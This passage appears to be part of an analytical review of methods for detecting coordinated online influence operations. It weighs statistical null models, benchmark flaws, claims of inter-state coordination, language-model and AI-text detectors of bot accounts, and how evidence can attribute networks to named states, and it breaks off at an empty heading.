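*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) estimates how similar each pair of accounts would be by chance. If a list has an account in the first column and a hashtag it used in the second, shuffling the second column gives every account random hashtags. Each account still uses as many hashtags as before, and each hashtag is as popular as before. This is the paper's null model, the description of how independent accounts would look.

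A pair's p-value is roughly the share of random similarities at least as high as the real one. If *b* out of *B* random similarities are that high, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*). Shuffling the full list each time would take too long, so the team approximated this by drawing items at random from the list, 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels.

In the data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Random accounts that used as few hashtags as the less active pair would rarely be that similar (p < 0.01), but random accounts that used as many as the much more active pair would usually be even more similar (p > 0.9). This is because accounts that post constantly all end up using the popular hashtags in similar proportions. The median similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags,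 counting repeats, to above 0.9 for two that had each used 500.

Silva and colleagues conclude that the first pair is likely to be coordinated and that the second is not. Both conclusions seem too strong. A high p-value means only that the similarity is not evidence of coordination, and two busy accounts run from the same office could easily have a high p-value. A low p-value is also weak evidence when so many pairs are tested. In the Cuban data, fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 linked pairs had a p-value below 0.01, which is about as many as independent accounts would produce by chance.

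The team also combined the p-values. Their best-performing version multiplied each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. The lower the final number, the more suspicious the account. Because the p-values are not independent, the final number can rank accounts but doesn't give the probability that an account is coordinated.

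The team tested the ranking on nine labelled operations. Each operation had a set of control accounts, ordinary accounts that had posted on the same topics at the same time. The AUC is the chance that a random operation account ranks as more suspicious than a random control account.

| Operation | Operation accounts ranked | Control accounts ranked | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 | 1.00 |
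| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 | 0.34 |

The mean is about 0.75, but results varied widely between networks. The method separated the Venezuelan accounts from the controls almost perfectly, whereas in Iran 6 it rated the control account as more suspicious about two times in three. An investigator applying it to a new network would not know which result to expect.

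The method could rank only accounts that had shared enough items. This excluded more than 96% of the controls and about half of the operation accounts (91% of those in Iran 4). As a result, nearly half of the ranked accounts belonged to operations, a far higher base rate than an investigator is likely to face.

Silva and colleagues also note that their null model does not account for timing, topics or communities. Two strangers who support the same football club might share far more than the model predicts. If an operation made a hashtag popular, the model's baseline includes that popularity, which can hide the operation.

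### How strong must coordination be?

A method may fail to find a network because the method is poor or because the traces are too faint for any method to detect. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) try to distinguish these cases by looking at timing. For each item that two accounts both used, they calculate the average wait between one account's action and the other's next action on the same item. They then randomise the timings 100 times and count how often the average wait is at least as short as the real one, which gives a p-value for the item. A standard formula (Fisher's method) combines the p-values for all the items that the pair shared.

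Each pair of accounts then gets a score of −ln *p* − 1. Independent pairs average 0, and a p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2. If *k* of the *n* accounts are coordinated, their scores form a *k* by *k* block in the *n* by *n* grid of all scores, and the scores in that block are higher than the rest. The block's average score is called the signal. Iannucci and colleagues adapted existing mathematical results on how strong a block must be for anyone to detect it, and used them to define three regimes.

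Detection is impossible if the signal is below the smaller of

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)) and √2 *n*/*k*².

It is easy if the signal is at or above the smaller of

√*n*/(*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1))/(*k*(*k* − 1)).

Between the two it is hard.

"Impossible" means that, below the first boundary, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real network add up to at least 0.34, whatever test the investigator uses. "Easy" means that at least one of two fast tests works. One adds up every score in the grid. The other, a spectral test, uses the grid's largest eigenvalue, which a sufficiently strong block raises. In the hard regime, checking every possible group might reveal the network, but this is infeasible because there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000.

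For *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 100, the first boundary is √(2 × 4.605/99), or about 0.31, because the alternative, 1.41, is larger. The second is 100/99, or about 1.01, because its alternative is 1.43. The result depends heavily on the size of the network:

| Coordinated accounts among 10,000 | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

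At a signal of 1.01, the p-values in the block have a geometric mean of about 0.13, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. Few people would find a single pair like that suspicious. The network is detectable because 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and the small differences add up. A network of 20 accounts has only 190 pairs, so each pair has to be much more unusual for the network to be detectable.

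In theory, looking at several types of action makes coordination easier to detect. If a network coordinates equally in *M* independent types, every boundary falls by a factor of √*M*, so four types would halve the signal needed. The benefit was smaller in the real data because different parts of an operation tended to coordinate in different ways. Every operation that was easy to detect from the pooled p-values was already easy to detect from one type of action.

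These boundaries are approximate. They assume a single uniform network and independent p-values, but the p-values for pairs that share an account are not independent. Calculating the signal also requires knowing which accounts belong to the network. The formulas are therefore more useful for judging whether a method could have found a network of a given size than for deciding whether one exists.

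### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci and colleagues measured the signal in the 26 labelled operations using four null models. All four keep the items each account acted on and randomise the times, but they differ in how much ordinary behaviour they preserve. The counts below are for 199 networks, most of which cover one type of action in one operation.

| Null model | What it preserves | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No signal |
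|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform-modality | The overall period in which accounts performed that type of action | 168 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Uniform-account | Each account's own active period | 162 | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Account-activity | The date of each action and the account's usual hours | 107 | 24 | 51 | 17 |
| Item-virality | The times at which accounts in general acted on the item | 72 | 13 | 14 | 100 |

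Suppose two people in the same city both share a news story over breakfast. The uniform models treat the timing as suspicious. The account-activity model allows for the two people usually being online at breakfast, and the item-virality model allows for the rush to share a new story. None of the four models allows for both factors, and one that did might also attribute real coordination to them.

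The choice of model matters a great deal, since the four models agreed on the regime only 22% of the time for networks based on a single type of action. However, the "no signal" count for item-virality is partly due to a flaw in the data. The datasets contain only a sample of ordinary users, so many posts and links appear to have been shared by exactly two accounts, and randomising the times provides no information in those cases.

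To test whether the regimes predicted success, the team tried to recover the operations with a spectral method. They measured the results with F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in the easy networks, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible ones. The best combination of action and null model reached 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best method in their 2025 comparison. But the team gave the spectral method the number of operation accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not know.

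### Dense groups that are not the operation

The team also found that the groups its search methods identified were nearly always denser than chance would explain, even when the search had failed. Under the account-activity model, one method found a significantly dense group in 47 of the 51 "impossible" networks, but it found more operation accounts than a random selection plausibly would in only 15 of the 51.

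Pooling all the types of action gave similar results. The median precision of the spectral method was between 0.04 and 0.22, so most of the accounts it picked out were controls. The groups it picked out also had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as those of the operations themselves. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that a dense cluster is not in itself evidence of coordination. A diagram of tightly linked accounts, even with a tiny p-value, does not rule out an ordinary explanation.

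Some of those dense groups may have been coordinating. The labels record whether Twitter linked an account to a state operation, so fan clubs and spammers count as controls. Seckin, Pote and colleagues assembled the data, and their paper, *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), gives the example of an operation that used the hashtag #crypto. The controls could then include a ring of cryptocurrency spammers, and correctly detecting that ring would count as a false positive.

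The choice of control data causes a more serious problem. The controls were accounts that had used the same hashtags as an operation on the same dates, with up to 100 posts collected per account from those dates. The data for the operation accounts covered their complete history, often spanning years. This difference alone can make operation accounts look more synchronised. If two accounts each post once at a random time during the same day, the chance that they post within a minute of each other is about one in 700. Over five years, it is less than one in a million. The uniform-account model would therefore assign a much lower probability to a one-minute gap between two operation accounts than to the same gap between two controls.

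Iannucci and colleagues suspected an artefact of this kind because the uniform models described ordinary users worst but recovered the operations best. They also suggest that Twitter may have caught mainly the operations that made little effort to hide, so the benchmark would contain too few of the careful ones. Panayiotou, Silva and both Iannucci teams all used this benchmark, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if each had used different data.

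Earlier work suggested that success on known operations might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier on patterns of coordination. Its F1 score was 0.98 on later activity by campaigns in its training data but fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because the classifier wrongly flagged more legitimate activity.

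### Did thirteen states work together?

One published claim of coordination has had an outside check. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations. They mapped every repost, reply, mention and quote between accounts attributed to different states, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, counting Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one.

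The study assumed much of this conclusion at the start, since one of its stated assumptions was that every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated. Its network included no ordinary accounts to show how often such interactions happen without coordination. The study found about 36,000 interactions between states in roughly 120 million tweets, and it included Uganda among the thirteen states on the basis of five interactions.

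Their case studies add some detail, but it can be interpreted in other ways. Accounts linked to Iran reposted accounts linked to Russia, mostly the IRA's. One of the Russian accounts posed as a page for Tennessee Republicans, and an Iranian operator might have reposted it without knowing that it was Russian. The Cuban and Venezuelan accounts belonged to "teams" that had their own emojis and hashtags and promoted their members. This looks more like organised behaviour, although it doesn't show that the two governments planned it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed substantial interaction indicated strategic coordination, and suggest that future studies compare such interaction with ordinary promotion of content.

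In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) added the missing comparison, using the controls that Seckin's team had collected. For reposts and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score. They multiplied the share of its activity directed at another state's accounts by the number of those interactions per post that state had published. A quiet account that often engaged with a small operation therefore scored higher than a busy one that sometimes engaged with a large operation. They also used five measures of similarity between accounts from different states, including shared links, similar wording and reposts made within ten seconds.

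For each pair of states and each measure, the researchers tested whether the operation accounts tended to score higher than the controls. None of the 197 tests was significant. Egypt and the UAE had seemed connected to Qatar when the researchers looked only at totals, but the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value they list is 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

For the tested states, this removes most of the support for the original claim, but it doesn't show that they never worked together. The test measures whether operation accounts in general score higher than controls, so it could easily miss a few dozen accounts colluding within two large operations. Wang and colleagues' Cuban and Venezuelan network had only 118 accounts.

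The controls may also have scored too high to be a fair comparison. If operation accounts and controls had behaved alike, roughly half of the 197 tests should have leaned towards coordination, and about ten should have been significant by chance. Pantè and colleagues list only nine that leaned that way. These expectations are rough because the tests overlap, but the controls do seem to have scored unusually high compared with the operation accounts. The operation accounts might really have avoided acting alike, or choosing controls by hashtag might have favoured very active users who engage with the same topics.

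The second study also covered only seven of the original thirteen states. It had no data for Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Indonesia, Honduras, Turkey or Uganda, whose accounts had initiated 43% of the interactions that Wang and colleagues counted. For those six states, the claim still rests on a count of interactions with nothing to compare it to. For some of the states it did cover, the study had only part of the data, such as 890 of the 31,119 Chinese accounts.

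## Can a language model's verdict on an account be checked?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different post for every fake account, so copied text is no longer a reliable sign of coordination. Ariyarathne and colleagues describe an early case, fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Researchers found the network because some accounts had posted messages revealing that a chatbot wrote them.

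Investigators can also use a language model as an analyst, giving it an account's posts and asking whether the account is a bot, what narratives it promotes or which known campaign it resembles. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 215 papers from 2019 to 2024 that covered both uses. Some reported detection accuracy above 98%, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots using language models escaped detection. These figures come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

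### What AI-written text is evidence of

Someone who drafts posts with a chatbot and publishes them under their own name is not running a bot or a fake account. So even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether software runs an account or whether its owner is misleading anyone.

Detection of AI-written text is now very good for long English texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 language models could tell AI-written essays, news, reviews and fiction from human-written ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones (0.01%). Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, did about as well.

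The false positive rate may be higher on recent writing. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human, though AI may have written some of them. If 1% of texts were AI-written and recall stayed at 97%, precision would be 99% with the lower false positive rate and 66% with a rate of 0.5%.

The texts in that study averaged 751 words, far longer than most social media posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on posts that language models had written in imitation of real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested them on the fox8 accounts. For single posts, the best AUC was 0.72. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts raised it to 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97. A verdict on an account can therefore be much more reliable than a verdict on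 one post. But the fox8 accounts had given themselves away and used an older model, so current networks are probably harder to detect.

### People whose own writing looks artificial

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese students and 5.1% of 88 essays by American schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI.

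Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector for Czech. Learners' grammatical errors made their Czech less predictable, which outweighed the effect of their smaller vocabulary. However, a detector without this bias can still fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of text. The simplest of the three, which they had trained mostly on newspapers and magazines, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT existed as AI-written.

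Error rates also vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers. False positive rates on manuscripts written before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 20% to 27% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. An accuser who says only that "an AI detector" flagged an account, without naming the detector, has therefore given almost no information.

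Whether a person's own writing counts as AI-generated after AI has edited it depends partly on the definition used. In their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram requires heavier editing before it counts text as AI-generated. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for scientific text with a separate class for AI-polished writing. The detector classed at most 3% of polished peer reviews as AI-generated, and its public demonstration groups polished text with human text. This grouping is better for judging whether accounts are fake, because people who use AI to correct their grammar aren't deceiving anyone about who is speaking.

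Light editing by AI can cause a language model to misclassify human writing as AI-generated. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly classified 99.2% of unedited human articles, but wrongly labelled about 5% as AI-generated after another model had lightly polished them.

### Asking a model about the whole account

Language models have done much worse when asked to classify accounts. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned to avoid an automated detector. The team gave four language models some examples and asked them to find the bots:

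| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Participants' combined reports | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Another detector in the comparison flagged every account and had a precision of 0.51. Flagging every account gives a precision equal to the share of bots, so about half of the scored accounts must have been bots. None of the four models did better than picking accounts at random, which would also give a precision of about 0.5. That precision would be respectable if 26% of the accounts were bots, as in the full experiment. The figures fit a test on 80 bots and 76 people, in which Mistral 24B would have wrongly flagged about 72 of the 76 people.

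These models are much weaker than today's best. The larger Llama's F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75 after the team trained it on labelled accounts from the same experiment, but investigators of a new network don't usually have such labels. Results also vary from one network to another, as they do with older detectors. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that LMBot, an existing detector based on a language model, had a precision of 0.91 on fox8 but 0.43 on a simulated botnet. The paper's own detector scored above 0.95 on both.

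In *X-Troll*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise accounts from two Russian campaigns and one Chinese one, and name the campaign behind each account. Without examples, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.52 for recognising the accounts and 0.40 for naming the campaign. The team's own system, which adds expert knowledge of propaganda to a language model, reached 0.65 and 0.55, but it flagged a genuine user who had discussed geopolitics in abstract terms such as "human civilization". Because the system chooses from a list of known campaigns, it can't identify a new operator.

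An investigator might also ask a language model which company's AI wrote the posts. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It and two other leading models each attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. Even a correct answer would not identify the customer who used the AI to write the posts.

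Narrative summaries are harder to score because researchers often lack a correct answer to compare them with. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to find manipulative narratives, and suggests a labelled collection of manipulative and ordinary posts as future work. Researchers can't calculate the method's precision or recall until that collection exists.

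### TeleTwin, a test with known operators

Outsiders rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform are coordinated. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating coordinated campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages posted from March to August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts. They then built a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the channels by imitating their posts from March to May, while real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news.

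Before using the simulation, the researchers added fictional campaigns of five to 20 invented channels to the real messages. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting worked when a campaign had that trait and were otherwise close to chance. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, in English and Russian, almost perfectly separated the campaigns that posted most often from the real channels. For the quietest campaigns, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

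To find 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector that looks for similar meaning also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With ten campaign channels among about 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and roughly 32 false ones. Among the real channels, it flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Many of these flagged channels relay the same sources, though some may have been coordinating.

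Every detector failed in the simulation. The AUC of the meaning-based detector was about 0.6, and finding 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the ordinary ones. The detectors failed mainly because the simulated channels' messages were too similar, with a typical similarity score about 40 times that of the real channels. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of attention to the conflict (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data), but on the first day of the June war its conflict messages only doubled, while the real ones rose more than tenfold.

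Some ordinary simulated channels began repeating the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. It might make the same mistake with real people whom a campaign had persuaded.

A testbed like TeleTwin can reveal that a detector misses a certain kind of campaign, because the researchers know exactly which campaigns it contains. It doesn't measure how common such campaigns are or how often the detector would be right about a real network. The invented channels were new and had no human operators, whereas real campaigns may use old accounts and adapt over months. TeleTwin also can't test attribution, since the research team ran every campaign.

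### Records needed to re-run a verdict

Two people can give a language model the same account and get different verdicts. To find out why, an outsider would need the following:

| Record | Use in a check |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact model version, settings and date | Run the same model, or establish that it no longer exists |
| Full prompt, including any examples | Repeat the question and try equivalent wordings |
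| Posts and profile data exactly as the model received them | Repeat the test after accounts change or disappear, and vary one detail at a time |
| Every output, including repeats and refusals | Measure how often the verdict changes |
| The model's original label, any human override and the reason | Separate the model's errors from the reviewers' |

The version matters because models differ so much in accuracy. Desai and colleagues measured how often a model correctly judged both who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. With the same prompt, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 27%, GPT-5.2 from 2025 scored 59%, and the best model in 2026 scored 91%. Sometimes the exact version is hard to identify. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of AI coding errors, logged the identifier that each provider returned, but DeepSeek's was only a general alias. A provider can also withdraw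 a tool, as OpenAI did with its detector of AI-written text.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. But these models are less accurate at this task. The best one Desai and colleagues tested got both judgements right 63% of the time. An accuser may have to choose between the most accurate model and one that a critic can still run in five years.

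Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's output. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis were setting up TeleTwin, minor rewording moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model gives the same label when researchers ask the same question in different words, and using the majority label. Repeating an identical prompt is a separate check, because the answer can vary even then. Neither check measures accuracy, since a model that calls nearly every account a bot will also be consistent.

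A model's explanation may not describe what drove its verdict. Of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, 9.5% cited a date as evidence that the text was older than modern AI. Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of Claude's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt, so the dates seem to have had little influence. The same edit changed 30 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts about who came up with the ideas. A checker can run this kind of test only with the original inputs. Tian and colleagues scored their system's explanations on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, but an explanation could do well on all four and still give the wrong reason.

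Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) calls for human review before any serious decision. But human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues asked 1,095 people which posts in a discussion came from bots, and the participants were right only 42% of the time. Trained investigators with account data may do better, but a record of the verdicts they overrode is needed to tell whether they removed more errors than they added.

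## What justifies the step from a network to a named state?

A classifier that finds a network produces a list of accounts. The list would look the same whether a ministry, a marketing firm or a few enthusiasts ran the accounts.

One network can also work for several clients. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), describes a group of bots on X that boosted posts from both Operation Overload, a campaign aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. Hardly anyone outside each campaign's own accounts amplified its posts, so the bots probably weren't just boosting whatever was already popular. The EEAS suspects that paying customers supplied lists of posts to boost. If so, an investigator who attributed the bots to Russia because they promoted Russian material would be wrong about who owned them.

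### Four conclusions that often get merged

When people say that a network "is Russian", they may mean any of the following:

- The operators work in Russia.
- The operators are Russian nationals.
- A Russian contractor runs the accounts for a client.
- The Russian government directs the work.

Locating a network's operators doesn't establish which state is behind them, because a government can hire people in other countries. In March 2020, for example, Facebook removed accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria had run on behalf of individuals in Russia, so an accurate location would have pointed to Africa.

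The Internet Research Agency is the best-known contractor. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a report for two research centres linked to NATO and the EU, note that the Russian government did not own the agency, though the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or instructions. This arrangement allowed Vladimir Putin to keep his distance from its work. Pamment and Smith criticise accusers for using undefined terms such as "Kremlin-backed", which blur the government's role. X's description of its 2026 accounts as "suspected Chinese" is also unclear, because it could mean any of the four conclusions.

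Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, adapt more precise terms from Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. An operation is "state-encouraged" if others control it and the government encourages it as a matter of policy. It is "state-shaped" if officials also coordinate informally with the people running it, and "state-coordinated" if the government coordinates the outside operators and gives them support such as technical help. In a "state-ordered" operation, contractors work under the government's command, and in a "state-executed" one, the government uses its own staff.

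Outsiders can often find evidence, such as officials repeating a campaign's claims, to support the weaker terms, but the stronger terms usually require evidence of contracts, payments or private communications.

### A country label on every profile

X began adding country information to profiles on 21 November 2025. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) lists the details on the new page, including the country where the user created the account, the country where the account is based and any username changes.

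Users quickly found that many popular accounts supporting Donald Trump's MAGA movement were based abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had identified several supposedly American accounts based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. If the location labels were right, those profiles were misleading. But a second Fortune article (2025) said there was no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states. Some owners may simply have wanted money, since X pays popular accounts.

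X's location labels are sometimes wrong. X placed Hank Green, an American YouTuber, in Japan and several Russian war bloggers in Ireland. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an older process for estimating locations, according to Social Media Today. He said the country of creation was also wrong for some old accounts, particularly if the owner had used a virtual private network (VPN) or a device that sent traffic through another region's servers. An honest user may also have signed up while travelling, and a dissident may use a VPN for safety.

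Even if X gave the wrong country for only 1% of accounts, anyone who checked 100,000 genuine American ones would find 1,000 apparent foreigners.

A label is more useful when an account is already suspect for other reasons. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran's government controlled a group of accounts posing as British people interested in Scottish independence. Huo (2025) reports that one of them now carried the label "Connected via Iran Android App". Few people in Scotland would be given that label by accident, and someone hiding their location would have little reason to choose Iran. The label is therefore good evidence that the account was connected to Iran, though it doesn't show that the government controlled it.

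### Evidence of ownership

Pamment and Smith divide the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. The table below lists documents separately because they can reveal a client, which the other kinds of evidence rarely do.

| Evidence | Who can see it | Who can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public technical records, such as domain registrations | Anyone | Anyone, while the records last | Unrelated sites often share the same hosting company |
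| Logins, devices and IP addresses | The platform, and agencies with legal access | Few others | Operators use VPNs and rented equipment |
| Payments | Banks, advertising companies and investigators | Courts, and readers if someone publishes the records | A middleman can hide the client |
| Working hours, language and reused material | Anyone who has the posts | Anyone who has the same posts | Countries share time zones and languages, and imitators copy known habits |
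| Who benefits | Anyone | Anyone, but it is hard to prove false | Several states may want the same outcome |
| Leaks, contracts and court filings | Whoever obtains them | Readers, if the documents are public | Documents can be forged, selective or boastful |

Smith and colleagues give two examples of public technical evidence, a shared analytics code and a shared name server (a machine that tells browsers where to find a site), and the name server is much stronger evidence. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for substitute websites and found new domains that had the same Google Analytics codes as known RT sites and used RT's own name server. RT's Twitter accounts had also promoted one of the new addresses. An impostor could copy an analytics code from a public web page, but would normally need access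 to RT's name server to make it direct visitors to a new domain.

The other example is fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. Its owner had registered it as a "Private Person" with a large Russian registrar. It shared an IP address with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates, renewed about every 90 days. Smith and colleagues accept that none of these features proves anything alone but think that together they increase confidence in a covert operation. Even together, the features probably add very little, because a clue helps only if it is more common among covert sites than among ordinary ones, and plenty of small Russian websites must have all of them. The foundation's known connection to Prigozhin is far better evidence.

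Behavioural clues have a similar weakness. Posting from nine to six Moscow time also matches office hours in Istanbul, Nairobi and Riyadh, and in summer in Kyiv and Bucharest. Mistakes typical of Russian speakers could come from any country where people speak Russian, and a chatbot can now correct such mistakes. Anyone can copy an old slogan or picture, so reused material is better evidence if only the earlier operator could have controlled it, as with a password-protected account.

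Contextual evidence is the easiest to find. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found an analysis of the geopolitical background in 83% of them. Asking who benefits can suggest a suspect, but a volunteer who supports a government may post exactly what its paid operators would. Microsoft adds in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) that several countries often have similar priorities and that some run "false flag" campaigns, which imitate another country's. Palmertz, who presented a later version of Pamment and Smith's framework, discusses the risk of confirmation bias when analysts already expect interference.

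### How published frameworks reach a verdict

Pamment and Smith's framework is a grid. Its columns are the three kinds of evidence plus a legal and ethical assessment, which includes whether naming someone is proportionate. Its rows are the three types of source: public, held by a company, or secret. An accuser can use the grid to state which kinds of evidence support a conclusion without publishing the evidence. The grid doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

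It also helps to show when several accusations depend on the same evidence. Of the 59 reports, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made no attribution. Researchers often started from a platform's conclusion and then looked for public material that supported it. Three reports naming the same state may therefore all depend on one company's unpublished login records.

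Smith and colleagues tested the framework on a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts had collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and identified 86 clusters of related posts as pro-Kremlin. The team concluded with high confidence (80% or more) that the campaign was between state-shaped and state-coordinated. They cited posts published within minutes of each other, accounts posing as Ukrainian media and instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia, but they had no payment records or contracts.

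Their case is partly circular. The analysts had classed the 86 clusters as pro-Kremlin because of what the posts claimed and which channels shared them. The team then counted the posts' similarity to Russian state messaging as evidence of Russian responsibility. The instructions are stronger evidence, but they show government involvement only if the government had a role in the group that issued them. The label "state-shaped" seems plausible, but "state-coordinated" is harder to support because the team itself says that much of the evidence for it may be visible only to people with private data.

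The EEAS introduced its exposure matrix in 2025 to classify channels, such as websites and social media accounts, by their relationship to a state. The EEAS attributes official, state-controlled and state-linked channels to the state, but not "state-aligned" ones. In March 2026 it applied these categories to about 3,000 of the channels most active in the incidents it had recorded. It attributed 7% to Russia and 2% to China, leaving 91% unattributed.

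The EEAS takes the large unattributed share as a sign that much of the network consists of covert assets. That doesn't follow. The map links channels that appeared in the same incidents, so a sincere supporter who shared the same story could appear on it. The term "state-aligned" may also suggest a government connection that nobody has established.

VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, developed the "information manipulation set" so that analysts can follow an operation before anyone knows who runs it. A set groups behaviour, tools and resources that analysts presume come from the same actor. The EEAS uses the same definition. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026), confusion about how operations relate to each other has led to duplicate reports and exaggerated impressions of their scale. Grouping incidents could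 reduce that problem, but the for-hire bots on X show that different actors can use the same tool.

In France, VIGINUM publishes the technical findings and the government makes the formal accusation. On 6 May 2025 VIGINUM published a study of 77 operations by Storm-1516, which spreads staged videos and fake news sites, and described Storm-1516 as Russian. The same day, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) described Storm-1516 as a group "created by Russia as part of its information war". Ten months later the EEAS still listed it as "non-attributed" but aligned with Russia. France may have had better evidence, or France and the EEAS may have set different thresholds for naming a state. Readers who saw only one of these documents would misjudge how settled the question was.

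### What "moderate confidence" means

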